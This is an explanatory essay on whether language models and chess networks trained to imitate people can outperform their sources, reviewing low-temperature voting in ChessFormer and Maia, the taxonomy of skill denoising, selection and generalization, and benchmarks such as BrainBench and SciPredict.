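The incentive to learn factoring is real but tiny, since it would close only one part in 360,000 of the gap between the base model Kimi-K2-Base and the estimated floor. That gap is about 0.18 bits per token, assuming four bytes per token. If the same product appeared on many pages, a network could also save the 500 bits by memorising its factors, which would be much easier than learning to factor.

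No known system could earn this reward in a single pass. The product in the example has 1,024 bits, and the largest challenge number that anyone had publicly factored by December 1, 2026 had 896, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found a way to factor these keys with fewer resources. The method still takes too much computation to run between one token and the next.

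The rarity of factoring examples in text is not the main obstacle to learning to factor. O'Donoghue and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained networks only on factoring, with more than a billion examples in each long run. A text predictor that reads ten trillion tokens would see 10,000 examples if one appeared in every billion tokens. The factoring networks are diffusion models, which guess all the bits of both factors at once and then revise blocks of them over many steps. The table gives the share of unseen products they factored with the fewest and the most steps.

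| Maximum size of each factor | Parameters in the network | 1,024 steps | 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 325 million | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 20 bits | 325 million | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 bits | 12 billion | 0% | 0% |

For factors of 15 to 18 bits, each additional bit roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same loss. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned a kind of brute-force search. If the trend continued from 18 bits to 512, the training needed would grow by a factor of 2⁴⁹⁴, a number with 149 digits.

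The largest network helped factor one 68-bit product out of 15,523. It was paired with a classical algorithm that can complete a factor from the leading half of its bits. This result is close to chance, since guesses based only on the size of the product would have averaged 0.62 successes. The network had learned roughly how large the factors should be and almost nothing about their later bits. Text predictors might learn differently, but it is hard to see why they would do better with so few examples.

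If one case note about the patients with fevers occurs in every billion tokens, learning the connection with bats saves 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per token, nearly 2,000 times less than factoring. A network could still plausibly learn it, because assigning fever a slightly higher probability after a mention of bats already lowers the loss a little, and each further adjustment lowers it more. Learning only part of a factoring algorithm, by contrast, may save nothing. The size of the incentive is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce, because it also matters whether partial progress lowers the loss.

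### The dispute over "being a human"

Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task of GPT models is harder than being a human. Kulveit replies that the comparison looks like a type error, since being a human is not a task of the same kind. Part of a human brain's work is predicting its sensory input, which is as hard as predicting text if there is no limit on the accuracy required. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, and whose brain had to predict the combined results of a huge number of particle collisions.

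Astral Codex Ten describes predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people train on open-ended prediction all their lives and still end up with human abilities. An open-ended objective therefore does not guarantee unlimited ability.

Kulveit thinks that comparing the difficulty of two tasks makes sense only if one also says how well each must be done. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting the signals in one's retina well enough to live as a typical person. But it is difficult to say whether predicting text as well as GPT-4 does is harder than living as a person, because people cannot predict text that well and GPT-4 could not live a human life.

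Kulveit's more important objection is that the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but we can't infer how clever they are from the impossibility of the task. Another commenter imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but winning a third of the games is not difficult.

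Yudkowsky answered that he had been addressing a narrower argument, that AIs trained to imitate human text have no use for abilities humans lack and so will not learn them. He agreed that it would be false to rank the two tasks in the abstract. In a later exchange under the post, he confirmed a modest reading of his claim, that predicting text is harder than predicting it only as well as a human would. The objective therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. The same is true of chess and of calculating digits of pi, as was noted in the same exchange. This answers the argument that human text must produce human ability, but it doesn't show that text is special.

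One critic in that discussion still accused the post of a motte-and-bailey, which means suggesting a bold claim and retreating to a safe one when challenged. The bold claim, in the title, is about what the trained networks are, and the examples do not establish it. The safe claim is that the networks are trained to predict.

We can test the modest claim directly by having people predict tokens too. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 participants make 18,530 guesses about the next token in passages from web pages. They were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every participant in the comparison. The gap was considerably smaller when the researchers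 counted only tokens that were whole words, so part of it may come from the odd way models split up text.

Training therefore kept rewarding better prediction well past the human level. But GPT-Neo-125M was far worse than people at answering questions or writing code. A model can beat people at predicting text largely by learning which words and names are common, without being better at anything most people would call thinking.

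Other critics object that Yudkowsky's examples assume nearly perfect prediction, which nobody has shown current architectures can approach. His defenders reply that he never forecast that they would, and that a system could be dangerous long before it could reverse a hash. The question then is what abilities a good but imperfect predictor needs. In *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, the LessWrong user dxu asks whether a model would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output began to match human writing. Another user, habryka, strongly expects it to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as remembering far more facts than any person and writing code much faster. A model could have these large advantages and still reason less well than the people it learned from.

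The training objective therefore doesn't limit a predictor to human ability. A predictor can reduce its loss by becoming more capable than the writer wherever the writer chose the answer before the question, recorded an event without foreseeing it, or made a mistake that a better judge would have expected. Which of these abilities a trained network acquires is an empirical question, and the factoring experiments show that it sometimes acquires none, even when acquiring them would greatly reduce its loss.

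It is also unclear how much of a network's ability comes from copying human reasoning. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests comparing two ways for a model to forecast the outcome of a news story: predicting the outcome directly, and predicting what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. The direct forecast may benefit from patterns in the news that no person has put into words. But if the step-by-step forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability depends on reproducing human reasoning.

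## Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess networks only to predict the moves of weak players, and two of them played better than anyone in their training data. Whether this could also happen in networks trained on stronger players, or outside chess, depends on where the extra strength comes from.

### Three networks and their ratings

Zhang and colleagues drew the training games from about a billion that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. The three networks, ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, each have 50 million parameters and are named after the rating cap on their training games.

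Chess ratings estimate a player's strength from game results. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the mean rating on Lichess as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000. ChessFormer 1000 therefore learned from roughly the weakest 5% of the site's players.

The networks play from the text of the game alone, so they can write illegal moves. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature close to zero, the five attempts are nearly always identical, so the retries help very little.

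To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish. They had already rated these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142, based on several hundred games the levels played on Lichess against Maia, an older family of networks that imitate human players.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere, the paper gives ChessFormer 1000 a rating of about 1450, which is still far above everyone it learned from. ChessFormer 1500 played at about the level of the best players in its data but did not surpass them.

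### Voting by temperature

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain with a story. Ben, who has never played chess, faces Shannon, who is rated 1400, in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each of Ben's moves, the audience shouts suggestions, and Ben plays the loudest one. Everyone in the audience blunders now and then, but they rarely all blunder at once, so Ben plays better than any of them would.

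Sampling at temperature 1 amounts to asking one random member of the audience, while sampling near zero means playing the most popular suggestion. Suppose that a position offers one good move and two tempting errors:

| How the players choose | Best move | Error A | Error B | Success rate at temperature 1 | Success rate near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half find the best move, errors scattered | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
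| Fewer than half find it, errors scattered | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Most share one blunder | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The best move only has to be played more often than any other move, not more than half the time. In the second row, every player could even prefer an error. Half of them might choose the best move 40% of the time and error A 60% of the time, while the other half choose the best move 40% of the time and error B 60%. Overall, the best move would then be played 40% of the time and each error 30%. In the last row, the most popular move is a blunder, and a lower temperature makes the network play it every time.

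Proposition 1 rules out transcendence at temperature 1 for an ideal model of equally mixed players. Under Proposition 2, the model achieves transcendence at low temperatures exactly when always playing the most probable move would earn a higher average reward than the best player does. In that case, the model beats the best player at every temperature below some threshold. This follows because the model's reward approaches that of always playing the most probable move as the temperature approaches zero.

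The temperature formula printed in the paper differs from the standard one. With q as the model's probabilities, it is

softmax(q; τ)_y = exp(q_y / τ) / Σ_y′ exp(q_y′ / τ)

The standard formula applies this softmax to the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If a good move has probability 0.7 and a blunder 0.3, the printed formula gives the good move 60% at τ = 1 and 83% at τ = 0.25, while the standard one gives it 70% and 97%. The experiments probably used the standard formula, because the paper describes temperature 1 as the original distribution. The proposition holds either way, since both formulas concentrate all the probability on the most probable move as τ approaches 0.

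Proposition 3 applies to a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. Let ρ be the probability of a random move and |Y| the number of moves available. The best move then has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/|Y|, and every other move has ρ/|Y|. If the player moves at random nine times in ten and has 30 moves to choose from, the best move still has a probability of 13%, and each of the others has 3%. A model of this player is right 13% of the time at temperature 1, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Many games from one player are enough for this, because the best move is the most common choice across them.

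Proposition 4 is about k players who are each perfect in a different type of position and move at random in all the others. With five players, equally common types and 30 legal moves per position, the average of the players' move distributions gives the best move a probability of 1/5 + (4/5)/30, or about 23%, in every position, and each other move less than 3%. The most probable move under this average is therefore always the best one, while each player alone finds the best move only about 23% of the time.

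Both propositions assume that players who don't know the best move choose evenly among all the others, which scatters their errors as widely as possible. Zhang and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes. Each expert used its own distorted copy of the correct rule, so it made consistent mistakes that differed from those of the others. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. A model can therefore outperform the experts it learned from even if each makes systematic errors, provided that the experts don't share them.

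The chess networks also only approximate a vote over moves, because they write each move one character at a time, and the likeliest next character may not begin the likeliest move. If knight moves are together more probable than any other kind, a network near temperature zero starts with N, even when the most probable single move is a queen move.

### A few positions matter most

To see what the lower temperature changed, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For each of ChessFormer's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each one. This gave 382,000 comparisons.

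| Temperature | Average probability of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.80% | 22.61% | 44.00% | 56.27% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% | 47.84% | 60.37% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% | 54.26% | 66.86% |

The lower temperature gained an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. It changed little in most positions but helped a lot in a few, sometimes by more than 5 points. One would expect this if the network mainly avoids blunders, because a weak player can play reasonable moves for most of a game and lose it with one bad move.

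The network made about 38 moves per game, so at 2.15 points each it avoided giving away a total of roughly 80 points of winning probability. This is only a rough guide to its results, since both sides still make other mistakes.

The table also shows how far real players are from the idealised ones in the propositions, since choosing the most popular move removed some errors but left many. At temperatures near zero, the network still chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time and was more likely to lose than to win against Stockfish level 1.

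Zhang and colleagues call the effect "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In a familiar position, an accurate network at low temperature plays the move that the players it learned from choose most often. It is more consistent than they are because it plays the popular move every time, and over a whole game this makes its chess better than any of theirs.

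The researchers also found that several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This supports the claim that low temperatures remove errors, but the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it doesn't show that the models outperformed them.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not beat its sources

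Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because its players were too similar. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) also treats uncorrelated errors as a condition for this kind of gain.

To measure diversity, they sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions in which players had made more than 100 recorded moves. For each position they calculated

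normalised entropy = −Σ f(y|x) log₂ f(y|x) / log₂ |Y|

where f(y|x) is the share of players who chose move y in position x and |Y| is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the choices are spread evenly over all legal moves. The average fell as the rating cap rose, over 2,681, 3,037 and 3,169 positions for the three sets.

This fits their explanation but does not establish it. Entropy falls whether players agree on a blunder or on the best move, and only agreement on a blunder is bad for a majority vote. The measurement also leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. A more direct test would count the positions in which the most popular move is a blunder.

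Human players do share some blunders. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, shows a position in which a pawn move, b6, is tempting but wrong. Maia's models of weaker players predict that move, and the prediction changes only at a rating of about 1500. The paper also reports that when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

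McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found a similar pattern in positions that many people had faced. They trained a network to predict whether more than 10% of those people had blundered, and its accuracy was 76.9% on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Some positions therefore lead many players to blunder, though not necessarily with the same move.

Lowering the temperature can still help when players share a few blunders, but those blunders can prevent transcendence. Suppose that in 60% of positions errors are scattered, as in the first row of the voting table, and in the other 40% they are shared, as in the last row. At temperature 1 the network finds the best move in 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46% of positions, and at temperatures near zero it finds the best move in 60%. A player who finds the best move in 65% of positions is still better than the network.

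A limit of the networks could also explain the result. All three ended up at about 1500, although the strongest players they learned from ranged from 1000 to 1500. A network of this size, trained this way, may not be able to play much better than that when it has to keep track of the board from the text of the game. If so, more diverse data would not have helped ChessFormer 1500 much. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

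### Maia and its committees of players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine Maia networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Zhang and colleagues got the idea for their experiment from noticing that the network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently played at around 1500. Unlike the ChessFormers, the Maia networks take the board position as input and can choose only legal moves. They always play the move they assign the highest probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

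Anderson and colleagues explain the extra strength in the same way as the story of the auditorium. Playing against Maia 1100, they write, is like playing against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They add that every Maia plays above the level of its sources. The ratings of the Maia accounts on Lichess support this at the lower end but not at the top:

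| Network | Ratings of the players it learned from | Its own rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | up to 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | up to 1300 | about 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | up to 1500 | about 1500 |
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1459 (blitz) |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 (rapid) |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1591 and 1644 (blitz, at different times) |

Lichess rates Maia 1100 well above, and Maia 1500 a little above, the players each learned from. But both ratings Lichess has shown for Maia 1900 are about 300 points below those of the players it learned from. Whatever makes the best players better seems harder to imitate than the habits they share with weaker players.

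Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, which predict the moves of players 800 rating points apart, choose the same move in 65% of positions. Much of the difference between these groups of players must therefore lie in how often they play something other than the move both networks choose. A network that always plays its most probable move removes this difference.

The account ratings are only a rough measure. Blitz and rapid have separate rating pools, and people can prepare for an opponent that repeats itself. However, CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the research group's project page, notes that the accounts use a collection of openings because the networks would otherwise play the same moves every time. Some of Maia 1100's gain may also come from the filtering of its training data rather than from voting. The researchers removed fast games and all moves made after either player had less than 30 seconds left,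 so the network never learned the blunders people make in time trouble, but those blunders still count towards people's own ratings.

### Learning from grandmasters

The networks that clearly beat their sources all learned from players below the Lichess average. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) instead used the games of ten leading grandmasters, such as Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, to further train copies of small chess networks, including the three ChessFormers. The average rating in these games was 2817.

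The best starting point was a network of the same size trained on Lichess games with no rating cap. Playing its most probable moves, it scored 54.1% against the weakest level of Stockfish, which *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) puts at about 1300. The copies trained on grandmasters' games scored between 57.8% and 65.6%. A real grandmaster would win almost every game against an opponent at that level.

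Illegal moves were one reason for the poor results. The networks played only about 78% to 87% of their games without one, and a single illegal move lost the game. When the researchers allowed only legal moves, the average score of the five best networks rose from 64.1% to 77.1%. They also combined these five networks into one that weights the grandmasters differently depending on the position, and it scored about 69% without the restriction to legal moves. In all these tests, networks of this size stayed far below grandmaster level, even with the temperature effectively at zero.

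Strong players work through possible replies before they move. A network that chooses its move directly has to find the same move without doing this. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that imitation predicts people well but may not match the strength of experts. They added a search through possible continuations and penalised it for straying too far from the moves the imitating network predicted. In chess and Go, this improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that ordinary search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, so the penalty seems to matter.

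*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives the strongest result from human games alone. Its model, Allie, learned to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. It also learned to estimate who is winning, and it uses this estimate in a search that runs longer in positions where people would think longer. Against opponents rated about 2500, it played at grandmaster strength, which is roughly equal to strong human players but not above them. Reaching that level required search as well as prediction.

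### Models that learned from an engine

Some chess transformers are much stronger than any of these, but they did not get their strength from people. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) took the positions from ten million human games and discarded the moves the players chose. Stockfish 16 then estimated the probability of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

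Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without searching ahead. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Few of its test positions had appeared in training, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn superhuman judgement by prediction, but it is not transcendence, because the network's teacher was also superhuman. The two can be compared by their ratings against other programs, which were 2299 for the network and 2713 for its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues do not expect this kind of training to produce a model much better than its teacher.

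The training target also affected performance. Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks of 9 million parameters to predict either the value of every move or only the move Stockfish preferred, which is closer to predicting the next move in a transcript. The network trained on preferred moves solved 65.7% of test puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the one trained on move values, but much of the difference came from the larger number of examples that the value estimates provide.

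Later work has reproduced the general result. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* retrained the network for 200,000 steps instead of ten million and estimated its rating at 2682. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), the rating of a language model called Queen rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on the results of search. The ratings are based on 32 games per model, and Queen was still weaker than Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine.

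*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design both to predict human moves and to play strongly. It is unrelated to the ChessFormers of Zhang and colleagues. Trained on human games, the design became Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of people's moves, more than any earlier model. The same design added over 100 rating points to Leela when trained on games that an engine played against itself. Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major tournaments, but it also searches ahead when it plays, so not all of its strength comes from the games it learned from.

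## Language models that know or foresee more than any one writer

Chess suits voting unusually well, because players choose from a few dozen legal moves and weak players often go wrong in different ways. Writers more often make the same mistakes. If most web pages about a medical myth repeat it, a language model that always gives the most common answer will repeat it too. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Natalie Abreu and three colleagues at Harvard describe two other ways a model that only imitates its sources can outperform each of them.

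### Voting, specialists and combined facts

Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill denoising" for the effect seen in ChessFormer 1000, because a vote removes errors that the sources make independently. Skill selection is the earlier case, in which specialists write most of the text on their own subjects, so the model follows them even where most other people share a wrong belief. Skill generalization means combining facts that no single source had in full. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer could together work out whether an export ban covers a new encryption method, although neither could alone.

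Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for skill selection with two sources, a and b. Let r_x(f_a) be source a's average score on question x, and g(a|x) the probability that a text on that question comes from a. With unmodified sampling, an ideal model can beat both sources only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. In words, each source must tend to supply more of the text on the questions where it is the better of the two.

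We can prove this by adding the model's average gains over a and b. The model differs from a only when it follows b, so its average gain over a is E[g(b|x)(r_x(f_b) − r_x(f_a))]. Its gain over b is the same expression with a and b exchanged. If both gains are positive, their sum, which is the left side of the condition, is also positive.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Take the earlier chess players again. Player A finds the best move in 70% of openings and 10% of endgames, and player B in 40% and 80%. Suppose each supplies the same share of the games in the phase where that player is stronger:

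| Share supplied by the stronger player | Left side of the condition | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Player B alone averages 0.60. At a share of 60% the condition holds, but the model still does worse than B. It does better than B only when the share exceeds 70%, so a slight tendency for people to write about what they know may not be enough.

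### Experts in an invented world

To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no model had been trained on. They took the structure of a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones. The resulting world has about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, where the head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider.

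Each expert in this world is a simple program that writes paragraphs by filling in sentence templates from its own list of facts, some of which are wrong. A wrong fact names something of the right type, so a false place of death is still a place. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, to predict these paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is". They used no ratings or rewards, so the results come from next-token prediction alone.

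In the voting experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. After training on the answers of 100 such experts, GPT-2 completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. As in the chess vote, this worked because about 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, usually more than gave any single wrong one. At temperature 1, GPT-2 was about as accurate as a single expert.

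For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert more knowledge of some than of others. An expert who knew a share s of a topic wrote down each fact about it with probability

p = αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts write only as much about a topic as they know about it. At α = 0.8, an expert who knows nothing about a topic still writes 20% of the supposed facts. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, GPT-2 came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

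Voting, or choosing the most common answer, may also have contributed to this result. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a topic perfectly, the others know nothing about it, and α is 0.8. About 95% of the statements on the topic are then false, and voting works only if the false statements differ from one another. The experiment assigned errors at random, so its task was easier than learning a real subject on which many people repeat the same myth.

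For skill generalization, each expert knew one topic and made no mistakes. Suppose one expert knows where Glimmerhold died, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died. Answering takes two steps:

1. Glimmerhold → place of death → Galadron Abyss
2. Galadron Abyss → head of government → Morrathis Voidstrider

The researchers used a larger model here, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They trained it on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts whose halves belonged to the same expert's topic, then tested it on questions that combined two experts' topics. It learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with about 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often each answer occurs. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. When the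 model learned to write down the intermediate answer first, it scored more than 60%.

Abreu and colleagues expected some success because combining facts can be simpler than memorising answers. A model that memorises must store 80,000 two-step answers, while one that combines can store the 54,500 single facts and a rule for joining them. The low score without the written step shows that a network doesn't reliably learn the simpler method. Writing out the step makes the task much easier, because an expert has stated each half of the answer.

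A model that combines facts in this way could exceed even the authors' joint score in the earlier 20-question test by answering questions that none of them could answer alone. But the two experts could also have found the head of government by talking to each other, so the experiment shows pooled knowledge and a simple inference from it. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that its sources lacked even as a group.

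### Where the advantage in predicting words comes from

In a 2022 experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, the base model GPT-3 guessed the next token of real text correctly about twice as often as people did. The researchers ran a second experiment because training rewards good probabilities, not only good first guesses.

Because no one can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, the researchers showed 54 participants pairs of candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used 1,640 judgements to estimate human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 8 means as much uncertainty as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. People had a higher perplexity than the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The size of the gap is uncertain, since participants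 could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and some found the scoring confusing.

Shlegeris and colleagues reject an earlier estimate, from a 2020 presentation, that human perplexity is about 12, which is better than GPT-3's 20.5. They reject it because it extends a curve far beyond the data used to fit it, which were people's ratings of sentences from much weaker models.

Oh and Linzen (2025) explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that much of the models' advantage over people comes from memory. A child may encounter 100 million words by age 12, while some models train on 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore more likely than most readers to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo". It can also use every earlier word in a long text, most of which a reader has forgotten.

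Reading times support this explanation. People read unexpected words more slowly, and for years, language models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting where readers slow down. In studies from about 2022 onwards, this relationship reversed. Names were much more predictable to larger models than to readers, often because predicting a name requires knowing the relevant fact. Models trained on less text matched readers better.

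*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also points out that stored knowledge may explain the 2022 result, and that a model could win at this task and still plan badly. The comparison is therefore good evidence of pooled knowledge but weak evidence of better inference, and it doesn't test new ideas.

### BrainBench and the results of new studies

A model that can predict the result of a study it has never read about must do more than recall. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called BrainBench, built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different main result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions.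 The task was to pick the original.

The 171 human experts in the analysis were right 63.4% of the time. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for each question raised this to 66.2%. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the human average. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones.

Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models had simply memorised the abstracts:

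- Text that a model has memorised is unusually predictable to it, even when an ordinary compression program can't shrink the text much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not.
- Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although early versions of the older studies were more likely to have reached the training data.
- A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test abstracts or any preprints, also beat the experts.

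The researchers also tested whether the models could spot the changed result from the sentences containing it alone. Without the background and methods, the models did much worse, which suggests that they relied on how the result fitted the rest of the study. However, scientists usually write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening may hint at the outcome, though the human experts had the same hints and made less use of them.

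The models probably reached their answers differently from neuroscientists. Question difficulty had an average correlation of 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and people. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models combine many weak clues from more of the field than anyone could read.

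Base models outperformed the versions trained for conversation. The test took the abstract with the lower perplexity as a model's choice, so it measured the predictor without asking any character for an opinion. BrainBench is therefore strong evidence against a human limit on the predictor, but it doesn't show whether a character can exceed that limit. It also doesn't test whether models can come up with new ideas, since scientists had designed every study and written both possible results.

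### Forecasts in other sciences

A later test whose questions gave less help produced a much weaker result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) took 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, but most required a number or a written prediction. The 15 models, most of them post-trained assistants, got between 14% and 26% right, while experts got about 20%.

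The experts were far better than the models at telling which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of how feasible they judged a question to be. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. An assistant's stated confidence may therefore be less reliable than the predictor's probabilities, although the two tests also differ in subject and format.

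The assistants also failed to make full use of the facts they had learned. Background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and part of this gain came from facts they could already state when asked. When they wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell. The results thus show pooled knowledge but no clear advantage in inference. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

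In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a model to predict which of two ideas for solving the same AI research problem would score higher on a set of standard tests. They further trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up older papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while ordinary assistants did no better than guessing.

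To compare the system with people, the researchers selected 45 pairs on language-processing topics and had five specialists judge each one. The system got 29 right (64.4%), while the specialists' majority vote got 22 (48.9%). Picking the best specialist on each topic after seeing the scores raises the human total to 27 (60%), only two fewer than the system. On unpublished ideas, which the model could not have read about, the system was 63.6% accurate.

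Wen and colleagues' GPT-4.1 reached 77% when they trained it only on which idea had won, but about 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. They suspect that the written reasoning was poor because the model produced it while it could barely do the task. The better forecasts therefore came from learning patterns in past results, not from imitating human reasoning step by step. The system was no longer a base model and had learned directly from experimental outcomes. Its success at ranking ideas, which did not require inventing any, shows better inference from pooled records, but not that imitating researchers is enough.

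More recent work also finds that records of past experiments greatly help models predict research results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past comparisons of research ideas match or beat leading general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models. It finds that giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments could improve its ranking of new ones more than switching to another model or increasing its reasoning effort. These gains come mainly from pooled knowledge of what has already worked.

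### Forecasts made by simulated people

Social scientists have tested simulated characters more directly. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. They predicted 476 effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

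GPT-4 is a post-trained assistant, but the characters it played here were ordinary members of the public who did not need to know any social science. The forecast came from averaging their answers and comparing the averages. A group of characters can thus yield a forecast as good as a human forecaster's even if no character is unusually able. This result shows pooled knowledge of how people respond and is compatible with a human limit on each character's ability.

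A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right. If a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and the real effects are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the real effect.

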